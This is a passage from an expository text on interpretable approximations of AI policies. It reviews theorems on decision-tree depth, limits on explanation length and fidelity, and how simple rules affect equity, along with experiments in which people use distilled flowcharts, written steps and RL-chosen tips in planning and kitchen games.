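Subhash and colleagues define an explanation's compactness by the mental effort it takes to understand, but found that researchers' formulas for compactness measure some kind of size. A limit such as "at most ten leaves" would rule out the three-of-five policy, though most people could learn it in seconds.

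### Three possible cases for decision trees

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied when shallow trees can copy a policy that chooses between two actions. For a given policy and set of allowed question types, there are only three possibilities. First, trees may be unable to get close to the policy for some populations of patients. Second, trees may always be able to get as close as we like, but with no general limit on the number of questions. Third, a fixed number of questions per patient may be enough for every population and every level of fidelity below 100%.

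Bressan and colleagues proved that when a depth limit must work for every population, no policy falls in between, with trees that slowly get deeper as we demand more fidelity.

Let $c$ be the policy, $H$ the set of allowed questions and $P$ a distribution of cases. Let $\operatorname{depth}(\epsilon\mid P)$ be the smallest depth of a tree that uses questions from $H$ and disagrees with $c$ on at most a share $\epsilon$ of cases. The set $H$ must have finite VC dimension, meaning there is a largest number of cases that its questions can divide in every possible way. Questions like "Is the pulse above 120?" meet this condition. Then exactly one of the following holds.

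1. **Not approximable.** For some $P$ and some $\epsilon>0$, no finite tree is accurate enough.
2. **Approximable but not interpretable.** A finite tree exists for every $P$ and every $\epsilon>0$, but no function $f(\epsilon)$ limits the depth for all $P$, even if each $P$ only has to obey the limit once $\epsilon$ is small enough.
3. **Uniformly interpretable at constant depth.** There is a number $\kappa$ such that $\operatorname{depth}(\epsilon\mid P)\le\kappa$ for every $P$ and every $\epsilon>0$.

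In the third case, different populations and fidelity levels may need different trees, but each tree needs at most $\kappa$ questions per patient.

Bressan and colleagues illustrate the cases with a disk. The disk could be drawn on a chart of pulse against blood pressure, scaled so that the AI chooses "wait" for patients inside a circle of radius 1 and "doctor" for everyone else.

A tree that tests only pulse cannot approximate the policy, because two patients can have the same pulse while only one of them lies inside the circle. If half of all patients are like the first and half like the second, every such tree is wrong about half of them.

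If the tree can test which side of any straight line a patient is on, it can approximate the circle with a polygon. But in the second case, most patients lie very close to the circle, so the polygon needs many sides, and there is no limit to how close the patients can lie.

In the third case, no patient lies in the ring between radius 1 and radius 1.1. An octagon fits inside that ring, so eight questions are enough for a perfect copy, wherever the other patients lie. If the ring is a tenth as wide, the polygon needs 23 sides.

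The proof depends on whether trees of some fixed depth $d$ can always do slightly better than a coin flip, with an error of at most $1/2-\gamma$ under every distribution. If they can't, the policy falls into one of the first two cases. If they can, the minimax theorem from game theory gives a weighted mix of these trees that puts a clear majority of its weight on correct trees for every case in a finite sample. A limited number $r$ of trees from this mix is enough for a majority vote to be correct on the whole sample. One large tree can compute this vote by running the $r$ trees one after another, which takes at most $rd$ questions. With a suitable sample, the large tree is also accurate for the whole population.

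The fixed depth may therefore be far too large for a person. The paper also gives an explicit limit that grows with the desired fidelity:

$$\operatorname{depth}(\epsilon\mid P)\le\frac{d}{2\gamma^2}\ln\frac{1}{2\epsilon}.$$

If three-question trees can always reach 60% fidelity, this formula guarantees 95% fidelity with about 350 questions per patient. A much shorter tree may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

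For an ordinary form, the third case is trivial. If an AI reads only 40 yes/no boxes, a tree that asks about all 40 boxes can match its decisions exactly, so $\kappa$ is at most 40. Whether five questions would work nearly as well depends on the policy and the patients, and someone has to measure it.

Bressan and colleagues also leave open how to find a shallow tree and how much data that takes. The usual method starts at the top and repeatedly adds the question that seems most useful. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) proves that for some policies whose smallest exact tree has size $s$, this method builds a tree of size roughly $s^{\sqrt[4]{\log s}}$ or more, even if the tree only has to be approximately right. That size eventually exceeds every fixed power of $s$, so a huge distilled tree is weak evidence that the policy is complicated.

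### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that an AI can't perform well in a sufficiently complex environment and also have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. This applies to explanations of any form, including plain English.

These proofs use perplexity to measure performance, and lower is better. If $Q(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the AI gives the correct output $y$ for the input $x$, its perplexity is $1/Q(y\mid x)$. An AI that gives the correct answer with probability 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, or 3 bits on a logarithmic scale.

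The proofs use Kolmogorov complexity to measure how complex the environment is. $C(y\mid x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $y$ when given $x$. The text "01" repeated a million times has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

An explanation $e_x$ is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the AI's probability for every possible output, as precisely as anyone wants. Let $|e_x|$ be its length in characters and $L$ the largest number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain English text. Then

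$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)+L|e_x|+2\log_2\left(L|e_x|+1\right)\ \ge\ C(y\mid x)+c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the AI, the input or the output. The same inequality holds for averages over many inputs. When $C(y\mid x)$ is large, either the perplexity or the explanation has to be large too.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program that prints $y$. Someone who knows the AI's probabilities can give every possible output a code word, with shorter code words for likelier outputs. The code word for $y$ then takes about $-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)$ bits. The explanation, the code word and a fixed decoder together print $y$, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest program that does so. The remaining logarithm comes from the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

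Suppose the correct output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the AI's perplexity is 2,000 bits. If we ignore the constant, the explanation needs almost 8,000 bits, or about 1,140 characters. That is less than a page, so the theorem does not rule out readable explanations in every complex case.

The proof uses shortness as a proxy for interpretability, because people cannot take in an explanation that is too long. An AI's parameters, for example, are a completely faithful explanation of it, but too long to read. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter, while a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year.

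The theorem is less of an obstacle for the policies in this field than for chatbots. The power-grid controller chooses among 219 actions, and 8 bits can name any of them. $C(y\mid x)$ therefore can't exceed 8 by more than a constant, so the inequality hardly restricts the explanation of a single decision. It could matter if we treat thousands of grid states as one input and all the correct actions as one output. Even then, a short program might compute the correct actions from the states, and all the conditions except complexity could hold together.

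Nobody can check this for a real grid, because no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Suzuki and Wang only hypothesize that text generation is complex enough. Their reason is that programs wrote poor text until large language models arrived.

They also prove nothing about explanations that are 95% faithful, which they leave to future work. They point out that anyone willing to give up some performance can avoid the conflict by replacing the AI with a simple model. The distilled tree that ran the power grid by itself was a completely faithful description of its own policy.

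### At least one differing input

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proved a simpler result, the complexity gap theorem. Let $K(f)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes the AI's policy $f$, and $K(g)$ the same for an explanation $g$ that also chooses an action in every situation. There is a constant $c$, which depends only on the programming language, such that

$$K(g)<K(f)-c\quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(x)\neq f(x)\ \text{ for at least one input } x.$$

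If $g$ and $f$ agreed on every input, the shorter program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $f$ would not be as complex as we assumed.

The theorem guarantees only one input on which the rule and the AI policy differ. The difference is harmless if that input is a patient whose age someone typed as 430, but it may not be if the input is the only patient with a rare emergency. Rao also argues that no regulation can require unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people understand and negligible error all at once. The gap theorem alone doesn't support this if regulators measure average error, because a single input may contribute almost nothing to the average.

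A large neural network can also have a small $K(f)$. If a network with a million parameters has learned to call a doctor when three of five signs are present, a very short program computes the same policy. An overseer therefore can't tell from the number of parameters whether a short, exact rule exists.

A counting argument gives a stronger result, but only for a typical policy among all possible ones. Ten yes/no signs distinguish 1,024 kinds of patient, so there are $2^{1024}$ policies that choose between two actions. By Rao's count, programs of at most 350 bits, about 50 characters, can express fewer than $2^{351}$ of them. Each of these policies agrees with fewer than $2^{481}$ policies on at least 90% of the 1,024 kinds of patient. Programs this short can therefore match fewer than $2^{832}$ policies that closely, which is a tiny fraction of the total.

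But training doesn't pick a policy at random. The bail and seizure scores lose little accuracy, which suggests that many real decision problems have enough structure for a short rule.

### What simple rules do to disadvantaged groups

A short rule ignores most facts about a person, so it treats different people alike. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved that under certain assumptions a simple rule can always be replaced with a more complex one that is both more efficient and more equitable. In their model, an institution ranks applicants and admits the top share $r$. The model also applies to bail decisions, with release in place of admission.

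They make these assumptions:

- Each applicant belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. An applicant's true value depends on their features, and group membership makes no further difference.
- Among people with a more valuable combination of features, the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants is higher.
- Different sets of applicants don't have the same average value by coincidence.
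- The simple rule sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes some features and ignores the rest, as the leaves of a decision tree do, and everyone in a cell gets its average value as their score. At least one cell contains people of different value.

Efficiency is the average value of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them from the disadvantaged group. By the theorem, for every such simple rule there is another rule that is at least as good on both measures at every admission rate and better on both at some rate.

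Kleinberg and Mullainathan find the better rule by splitting a mixed cell. They move either disadvantaged applicants of above-average value ahead of the others or advantaged applicants of below-average value behind the others. Most of the proof shows that some move of this kind always works.

The following numbers fit their main example. A college has 1,000 applicants, and only those with both good grades and a strong essay would succeed there. (The theorem needs slightly different values for the other three combinations, but they make no visible difference here.)

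| | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Good grades and strong essay | 360 | 10 |
| Good grades only | 90 | 40 |
| Strong essay only | 40 | 90 |
| Neither | 10 | 360 |

To save time, the college looks only at grades. It has 250 places and fills them at random from the 500 applicants with good grades. The better rule first admits the 10 disadvantaged applicants who have good grades and a strong essay, then fills the other 240 places at random from the remaining 490 with good grades.

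| Rule | Admitted students who would succeed | Disadvantaged share |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 74.0% | 10.0% |
| Grades, with the 10 first | 74.5% | 11.8% |
| Grades and essays for everyone | 100% | 2.7% |

The last row shows that the theorem doesn't imply that the most accurate rule is the fairest. A college that reads every essay and ignores group membership admits only students who would succeed, but fewer of them are disadvantaged. The rule that improves on both measures uses group membership, which the law forbids in some settings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that "group" can also mean something like a poor region, which institutions often take into account, and that lawmakers should know what is lost by banning its use.

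The improvement may also occur only at admission rates the institution doesn't use. With 500 places, the first two rules both admit everyone with good grades, so the difference between them disappears.

A second theorem shows that when a simplified rule ignores group membership, the simplification creates a reason to discriminate that the full rule did not. For example, suppose that among applicants with good grades, 80% of the advantaged but only 20% of the disadvantaged also have a strong essay. A college that reads essays gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group, but one that doesn't read them can admit more successful students by favoring the advantaged group.

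This can also mislead people who use a distilled rule to audit an AI. Suppose the AI uses only grades and essays, but the analyst fits a short rule that can use only grades and group membership. The most accurate rule of this kind will favor the advantaged group, so the AI will wrongly seem to use group membership.

Point scores don't meet the paper's definition of a simple rule, because applicants can reach the same total in different ways. A more general version of the first theorem covers point scores that ignore group membership and rank people by the average value at each total.

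### Rules that cover only some decisions

These proofs don't rule out a short rule that is completely faithful where it applies and leaves other cases undecided. For the three-of-five policy, one such rule is "If the first three signs are all present, the AI calls a doctor; if all three are absent, it waits." If the signs occur independently, this rule covers 25% of patients when each sign is present in half of them, and 73% when each is present in 10%.

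Leaving out borderline cases can also put a limit on the length of a rule. In the disk example, excluding the patients in the ring moved the policy from the second case to the third. But some real patients are in the ring, and a nurse who uses the octagon gets an answer for them without knowing that it may be wrong. To recognize these patients, the nurse needs a second octagon just inside the circle. The AI waits for everyone inside the inner octagon and calls a doctor for everyone outside the outer one, and the rule makes no prediction for patients between the two. Using both octagons takes up to 16 questions instead of eight.

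Rao's results on smooth functions show how much simpler a rule can be when it covers a narrower range of patients. Suppose an AI calculates a risk score from ten measurements, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the score changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance between patients. Rao's general method approximates the score to within 0.1 by dividing the space of possible measurements into equal boxes and storing one value for each. This takes about a trillion boxes, but a rule for patients who all fall in one box needs only one value.

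Suzuki and Wang likewise recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behavior that matter for its use. Their theorem doesn't identify those parts. To find them, an overseer needs to know how much harm a wrong action would do in each situation, which VIPER estimates when it weights the training records.

A partial rule for high-stakes situations could be "The AI always calls a doctor when blood oxygen is below 92%." Researchers can test it on low-oxygen patients alone. If they find no exception in 3,000 independent cases, they can be 95% confident that the AI breaks the rule in fewer than about one in 1,000 such cases, as long as the AI and the mix of patients stay the same. A nurse who then sees the AI choose "wait" for a patient with 88% oxygen has a good reason to step in.

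## Flowcharts for planning, taken from an optimal policy

Designers can also shorten a rule by fitting it only to decisions that a short rule describes well. Skirzyński and colleagues automated this with an algorithm called AI-Interpret, turned its output into flowcharts, and had more than 400 people use them in a planning game. They knew the best achievable average score, so we can use their results to measure compression loss and execution loss separately.

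### Paying to look before choosing a path

In the game, a monkey climbs a tree along one of six paths and collects the rewards on the way. Three branches leave the start. Each has one node at the first step and one at the second, then splits into two nodes at the third. All 12 rewards start hidden, and the player can pay $1 of game money to click on any node and reveal its reward. The hard part is deciding which nodes to reveal and when to stop.

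| Environment | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | ±2 or ±4 | ±4 or ±8 | ±24 or ±48 |
| Decreasing | ±24 or ±48 | ±4 or ±8 | ±2 or ±4 |
| Constant | ±5 or ±10 | ±5 or ±10 | ±5 or ±10 |

The four possible values at a node are equally likely, so a hidden node is worth 0 on average. The increasing environment represents decisions whose distant consequences matter most. People tend to check those consequences too late.

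The policy here maps what the player has seen so far to the next click, or to the decision to stop and move. Let $b$ be what the player knows, $R_p$ the total reward on path $p$, and $b'$ what the player will know after clicking node $c$. The value of being in state $b$ is

$$V(b)=\max\Big\{\max_p \mathbb{E}[R_p\mid b],\ \max_c\big(-1+\mathbb{E}[V(b')\mid b,c]\big)\Big\}.$$

The player can either stop and take the path that looks best or give up 1 point to click on another node. Suppose a player in the increasing environment has found a 24 at the third step. Clicking on another third-step node has a one-in-four chance of revealing a 48, which would add 24 points, so the click gains about 6 points on average before subtracting the 1 point. Once the player has found a 48, another third-step node can at best match it, so the player should stop.

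Skirzyński and colleagues solved this equation exactly with dynamic programming, which works backwards from states where the player has nothing left to learn. The solution is far too long for a person to use, because there are over 16 million ways to fill the tree with rewards and even more states in which the player knows only some of the rewards.

### How AI-Interpret finds a rule

The researchers ran the optimal policy for 64 rounds in each environment and recorded its choices. They also built a vocabulary of 14,206 true/false statements about a possible click, such as "this node is at the farthest step among the hidden nodes". AI-Interpret then works as follows.

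1. Turn each recorded choice into a list of yes/no answers, one per statement.
2. Group choices with similar answers into clusters (18 or 23, depending on the environment), and ignore any cluster that holds less than 2.5% of the choices.
3. Rate each cluster by how well a formula describes it, multiplied by its share of the choices.
4. Search for formulas that allow the recorded choices and forbid those the optimal policy rates lower. A formula is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made of conditions joined by "and". The search starts with one condition per alternative and goes up to five.
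5. Play 100,000 rounds with each formula, picking at random among the clicks it allows. Set aside formulas that score clearly worse than the best one, then keep the formula with the fewest conditions.
6. Stop if this formula earns at least 70% of the optimal score. Otherwise, drop the cluster with the lowest rating and go back to step 4.

The procedure approximates the solution to an optimization problem. With $\rho_f$ for the rule that formula $f$ describes and $(s_i,a_i)$ for the recorded states and choices, it looks for

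$$\max_f\ \sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[\rho_f(s_i)=a_i\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{J(\rho_f)}{J(\pi)}\ge 0.7,$$

with at most five conditions in each alternative. AI-Interpret thus seeks as much fidelity as it can get among short rules that perform well enough.

Dropping whole clusters made finding a rule much more reliable. In 120 test runs across four kinds of environment, AI-Interpret found a rule every time. The method it builds on, which has to describe all the choices at once, succeeded in 26 runs. A version that discarded choices at random succeeded in 40.

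But the rule may not describe much of the policy. The rules were based on an average of 84% of the recorded choices in the increasing environment, and only about 52% in the other two. The formulas from AI-Interpret still give an answer in every situation, including the kinds whose examples the algorithm discarded, whereas a partial rule leaves some cases undecided. Someone using a formula to predict the optimal policy would get no warning when they reached one of those situations.

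The researchers wrote the building blocks of the vocabulary, translated the finished formulas into questions by hand, and adjusted the wording after pilot tests. One formula became the question "Is it on the highest level among unobserved nodes?"

### Three flowcharts and their scores

The resulting strategies are short.

- **Increasing:** click third-step nodes until a 48 appears, then move.
- **Decreasing:** click the three first-step nodes, then move.
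- **Constant:** click first- and second-step nodes on the most promising path until a 10 appears, then click the two third-step nodes beyond it. Move if the best path now runs through the 10, and otherwise go back to the first- and second-step nodes.

In simulations the optimal policy earned 39.97, 30.14 and 9.33 points per round in the three environments. The flowcharts, followed perfectly, earned 39.17, 28.47 and 7.03.

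With the decreasing flowchart, the best of the three first-step rewards is 48 with probability 37/64, 24 with probability 19/64, -24 with probability 7/64 and -48 with probability 1/64. The average is 31.5 points, or 28.5 after subtracting one point for each of the three clicks. A player who stopped clicking after finding a 48 would still get 31.5 points on average but use an average of only 2.3 clicks, for a score of 29.2. Adding this stopping condition would recover about two-fifths of the compression loss.

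Players who follow the increasing flowchart lose some points because of how its question is worded. In 18% of rounds, none of the six third-step nodes hides a 48. The highest hidden nodes are then at the second step, so a player who takes the question literally clicks those and then the first-step nodes, losing up to six more points. A rule that stopped after the third-step nodes would earn about 39.7 points.

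### Four experiments

Skirzyński and colleagues recruited participants online and gave each ten test rounds. In the first three experiments, one group planned in its own way and the other had the flowchart on screen. Agreement is the share of a person's clicks that fit the flowchart, with missing clicks counted as errors. The score is the sum of the revealed rewards on the best path minus the cost of the clicks, so luck with unrevealed rewards doesn't affect it.

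| Experiment | People without / with the flowchart | Median agreement | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, increasing | 78 / 79 | 46.6% / 74.1% | 33.25 / 36.80 |
| 2, decreasing | 70 / 76 | 44.7% / 65.7% | 22.85 / 24.45 |
| 3, constant | 60 / 59 | 33.5% / 54.0% | 4.00 / 6.20 |
| 4, all three, against feedback | 226 / 214 | 34.9% / 49.8% | 14.25 / 20.10 |

Agreement rose clearly in every experiment. Scores rose clearly in the first and third, but the gain in the second could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). People already tend to look at the nearest rewards first, which is the right habit in the second experiment's decreasing environment, so they had less to learn from the flowchart.

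Participants needed much more preparation to use the third flowchart. They practiced its questions until they had answered each at least 15 times with at least 75% accuracy, and the experiment took 51 minutes on average, compared with about ten for the first. The researchers excluded 30 of the 149 recruits for needing four or more attempts at a quiz. The results therefore come from people who had been trained and screened, and whom the computer led through the questions one at a time during the test.

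In the fourth experiment, the people without a flowchart received feedback instead. After each round they learned whether their first move had led onto the best path, and after a wrong move they had to wait for a time proportional to the points lost. The flowchart group scored higher in the increasing and constant environments, but there was practically no difference in the decreasing one (p = 0.94). The feedback group improved over the ten rounds but did not catch up.

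This training was weak because it gave no guidance on which nodes to look at. Someone who had planned well could still get a penalty if the best path depended on a reward that wasn't worth revealing. The computer tutor of Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), which responds to each click as the learner plans, would be a tougher comparison. Practice with it beat conventional training, and the benefits lasted and carried over to a harder task.

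### Where the points went

The table splits the lost points into compression loss and execution loss, both as percentages of the optimal score. It uses mean scores, because performance $J$ is an average, and gives medians in brackets.

| Environment | Optimal policy | Flowchart followed perfectly | People with the flowchart | Compression loss | Execution loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 39.97 | 39.17 | 34.47 (36.80) | 2.0% | 11.8% (5.9%) |
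| Decreasing | 30.14 | 28.47 | 24.02 (24.45) | 5.5% | 14.8% (13.3%) |
| Constant | 9.33 | 7.03 | 5.95 (6.20) | 24.7% | 11.6% (8.9%) |

In the increasing environment, the median participant reached 92% of the optimal score, but the mean was only 86% because some people did very badly. In an emergency room, the patients of people who did badly would matter too, so the mean is the better guide to how much a rule helps.

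The split suggests what to improve in each environment. In the increasing environment, a perfect rule could add at most 0.8 points, while perfect use of the existing rule could add 4.7. In the constant environment, the rule loses 2.3 points and imperfect use loses 1.1. Adding a condition or two might help there, but only if people can still follow the longer flowchart. Half of them already agreed with the short one on 54% of their clicks or fewer.

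Low agreement with the flowchart reduced performance relatively little in the constant environment. Rewards there are never larger than 10, and a click the flowchart forbids can still reveal something useful. Closer agreement with a rule does not always mean better performance, for people or for distilled trees.

The execution loss in the decreasing environment is the most surprising, since the strategy amounts to looking at the three nearest nodes and taking the best branch. Given the spread of scores, the mean is accurate to about 1.7 points either way, so chance doesn't explain a shortfall of 4.5 points. The flowchart's format may explain it, because the flowchart doesn't name the next node to click. The user has to pick a candidate, answer the questions about it, click it if it passes, and repeat with other candidates until no hidden node passes.

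The way the researchers paid people also affects these figures. The flowchart group was told to follow the chart and earned a bonus for doing so, while the comparison group earned a bonus for its score. The difference in agreement is therefore hard to interpret, because only one group had any reason to agree with the chart. The flowchart group's higher scores are more convincing, since it earned no bonus for them. But people who are free to ignore a rule may follow it less closely, so their execution loss could be larger.

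The game also differs from overseeing an AI in more important ways. It had no deadline, and its optimal policy was the exact solution to a small puzzle. The standard methods for solving such puzzles cannot handle more than 20 to 30 nodes. The results are evidence that people can decide better with a distilled rule in place of the machine. They don't test the other two uses of a rule, predicting what the policy will do and noticing when it goes wrong, because participants didn't have to do either.

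### Steps instead of a chart

Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, tested whether the format was the problem by comparing the flowchart from the constant environment with written steps for the same strategy. To isolate the format, they removed the rewards from the task and used colors to mark the relevant features of each node. The written version told people to click nodes marked green and orange until they found a 10, then nodes marked blue and pink.

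| | Flowchart (21 people) | Steps (21 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| Time per round | 31.6 seconds | 21.0 seconds |
| Mean score the clicks would have earned | 5.5 | 6.6 |

People followed the steps a third faster and more accurately. The strategy earns about 7 points if followed perfectly, so the execution loss would fall from about 1.5 points to 0.4. With so few people, though, the difference in scores could be due to chance (p = 0.09). For rules people must carry out under time pressure, the ten seconds may matter as much as the points. Part of the advantage would probably disappear without the colors, because people would have to work out themselves which path currently looks best.

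Becker and colleagues wrote these steps by hand, then built an algorithm, DNF2LTL, to produce such steps from AI-Interpret's formulas. It checks which alternative in the formula applied at each point in the recorded rounds and puts the alternatives in that order. Next it looks for a condition that becomes true whenever the policy switches from one alternative to the next, and adds it as an "until". Finally it removes conditions that don't help to explain the records. A dictionary, also written by hand, translates the result into English.

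For the increasing environment, the algorithm produced a single repeated step: look at the most distant outcomes until you have seen them all or found the best possible one. This version stops after the third step, so it avoids the wasted clicks that the earlier flowchart's wording allowed.

### Hotels, mortgages and investment projects

Becker and colleagues also gave this advice to people in two more realistic tasks. In one, participants planned a road trip to a city with an airport and paid $10 to look up the hotel price in any city on the way. Prices varied most at the final destinations. In the other, they chose among three mortgages after revealing up to three interest rates. Each rate covered the first year, the next five years or the 25 years after that. Of the 109 participants in the analysis, 55 saw the advice above the task in every round. They were free to ignore it, and both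 groups earned bonuses for good results.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Road trip: mean agreement with the strategy | 27.9% | 49.8% |
| Road trip: mean score | 237.4 | 276.3 |
| Mortgage: mean agreement with the strategy | 50.4% | 82.9% |
| Mortgage: chose the cheapest | 46.8% | 80.7% |

So people do use such advice when nobody pays them to. But they often departed from it, especially on the road trip. In 35% of the rounds where they departed from it, they looked at the nearest outcomes first, and in 21% they looked at nothing. In another 31%, they started correctly and then stopped following the advice, usually at the second click.

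The tasks favored the advice. The mortgage with falling rates was the cheapest in every round, so a participant who worked this out once could keep choosing it. Real borrowers often can't look up the rate they will pay in 20 years. The researchers took the strategy from the monkey game and replaced its nodes and rewards with hotels and prices in one task and interest rates in the other. They didn't compute an optimal policy for either task, so we can't split the remaining shortfall into compression loss and execution loss.

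Becker and colleagues also couldn't tell whether participants understood why distant outcomes deserved attention or just did as they were told. This matters because an overseer who follows a rule without understanding it won't notice when it stops applying. An earlier experiment suggests that understanding doesn't transfer far beyond the task where people learned the strategy. In *Encouraging far-sightedness with automatically generated descriptions of optimal planning strategies* (2021), people who had learned a strategy from such a description used it in a similar task with a different story, but their financial decisions did not clearly improve. In the later mortgage task, the advice stayed on screen.

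The most realistic of these tests used no written rule. *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects* (Heindrich and Lieder, 2024) modeled an Iranian financial institution's choice among five investment projects. Six experts of differing reliability could rate each project on six criteria. Participants could pay for at most five ratings before choosing.

In this task, the AI asks the most reliable expert to rate a project on the most important criterion. If the rating is below 5 out of 5, the AI asks about another project. If it is a 5, the AI asks a second reliable expert and chooses the project if that rating is also a 5.

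Heindrich and Lieder randomly assigned 301 people to a tutor that responded to each of their requests, a sham tutor that gave random feedback, or no tutor. After ten practice rounds, the group with the real tutor scored 0.33 on a scale where asking at random scores 0. The other two groups scored 0.02 and -0.02, and the AI's strategy scored 1.17.

Tutored participants made the same request as the AI 43% of the time, compared with 25% for people without a tutor. Most of them learned whom to ask, but hardly any learned the last step. After a first rating of 5, they asked about the same project again in only 11% of rounds, compared with 7% without the tutor.

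Little of this shortfall can come from compressing the strategy into rules, because three or four sentences describe the strategy almost completely. People had to infer it from feedback on their choices, and ten rounds were not enough. Heindrich and Lieder didn't test telling people directly to get a second opinion on any project with a top rating.

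## One-line tips in a simulated kitchen

A designer who knows where people go wrong can give them one tip and leave the rest of the strategy to them. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) tested such tips in a computer game about running a kitchen. Its algorithm compares people's recorded play with an AI's policy and picks the single tip that should help those people most. In the harder version of the game, about a fifth of the people who saw the algorithm's tip eventually played perfectly, although most ignored it at first. People who saw another tip, which also described perfect play, did worse than people who saw none.

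### Four burgers and three workers

The player manages a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who have to prepare four burgers in as few time steps as possible. For each burger, someone must chop the meat, then cook it, then plate it. Whenever a worker is idle, the player decides which waiting task to assign, if any. The workers take different numbers of steps:

| | Chop | Cook | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|
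| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Players learn how long a worker takes to do a task only by assigning the task to that worker. They also have to plan ahead. For example, if the server is idle and the only waiting task is cooking, the player can either have the server cook, which takes 12 steps, or leave the server idle until a burger is ready to plate.

With all three workers, the best possible result is 20 steps, and the server never cooks. In the harder version, the chef has left and the best possible result is 34 steps. The sous-chef and the server must then cook two burgers each, although the server takes 50% longer to cook one. The sous-chef must also chop three of the four burgers and plate two.

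### How the algorithm picks a tip

A tip has the form "if condition $\psi$ holds, take action $a$". Where the condition doesn't hold, people carry on as before. Let $\pi_H$ be the policy people already follow and $\pi_H\oplus\rho$ the same policy with tip $\rho$ added. The best tip is the one that gives the highest performance:

$$\rho^*=\arg\max_\rho J(\pi_H\oplus\rho).$$

Testing every possible tip on people would cost too much, so the algorithm estimates the effect of each tip from recorded play. It scores actions by $Q^*(s,a)$, as VIPER does. Each step in the kitchen costs one point, so a value of -12 means that the round would last another 12 steps if the player took action $a$ and the AI then took over. The algorithm goes through the records, replaces people's actions with the tip's action wherever the tip applies, and picks the tip with the highest total value:

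$$\hat\rho=\arg\max_\rho\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}Q^*\big(s_{i,t},(a_{i,t}\oplus\rho)(s_{i,t})\big).$$

Here $k$ is the number of recorded rounds, and $a_{i,t}$ is the player's action at step $t$ of round $i$. The expression $(a_{i,t}\oplus\rho)(s_{i,t})$ is the tip's action where the tip applies and the player's action elsewhere.

The derivation starts from the identity behind VIPER, which gives a policy's shortfall as the sum of $V^*-Q^*$ over the states that policy reaches. We can write this sum for people with the tip and for people without it, then subtract one from the other. If both reach the same states, the $V^*$ terms cancel:

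$$J(\pi_H\oplus\rho)-J(\pi_H)\approx\mathbb{E}_{\pi_H}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}Q^*\big(s_t,(\pi_H\oplus\rho)(s_t)\big)-Q^*\big(s_t,\pi_H(s_t)\big)\right].$$

The approximation assumes that the tip barely changes which states people reach. The three-hour power grid from the VIPER example shows how this assumption can fail. An operator who always waits goes through one calm hour and two strained ones. For the tip "rewire when the grid is strained", the formula predicts a gain of 10 + 4 = 14 points, which is correct. For "rewire when the grid is calm", it predicts a gain of 6, because the records contain only one calm hour. But an operator who followed this tip would keep the grid calm throughout and gain 20 points. The algorithm would therefore pick the worse tip.

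Bastani and colleagues report that, in practice, their tips didn't much change which states people reached. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the harmful tip, which is that people who followed it reached states they didn't know how to handle.

For the kitchen, the researchers trained a neural network to play the game and a random forest to estimate $Q^*$ from its play. Raw tips such as "assign the cooking of burger 1 to the chef" were too specific to be useful, so the researchers merged them into counts like "the chef should cook twice". They discarded tips that applied in fewer than 10% of the recorded states or contradicted the neural network more than half the time. The records came from the slowest quarter of players, but the algorithm picked the same tips when it used all players' records.

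### Two kitchens and four groups

To collect records, the researchers had 183 people play with the full kitchen and 172 play a version in which the chef leaves after two rounds. None of them saw tips from the algorithm. Afterwards, each player picked from a list of 13 or 14 tips the one they thought would most help future players.

The researchers then randomly assigned new players to four groups. One group got no tip, one got the algorithm's tip, one got the tip with the most votes from earlier players, and one got a tip we call the copying tip. The copying tip came from a similar method that replaces $Q^*$ with the number of times the optimal policy takes an action in a given state, so the method favors frequent actions even when they have little effect on the outcome.

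| | Full kitchen | Kitchen without the chef |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's tip | Chef should never plate | Server should cook twice |
| Players' tip | Strategically leave some workers idle | Server should cook once |
| Copying tip | Chef should chop once | Sous-chef should plate twice |

In the full kitchen, 1,317 people played three rounds. By the last round, 35% of those with the algorithm's tip played optimally, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

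In the other experiment, 1,011 people played two rounds with the full kitchen and then four without the chef. They were shown tips only after the chef had left. The average step counts come from the *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri.

| Rounds without the chef | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Optimal play in round 4 |
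|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | 38.73 | 38.21 | 38.17 | 37.82 | under 1% |
| Algorithm's tip | 38.19 | 37.77 | 37.25 | 37.14 | 19% |
| Players' tip | 38.26 | 37.85 | 37.62 | 37.62 | under 1% |
| Copying tip | 38.74 | 38.38 | 38.42 | 38.37 | under 1% |

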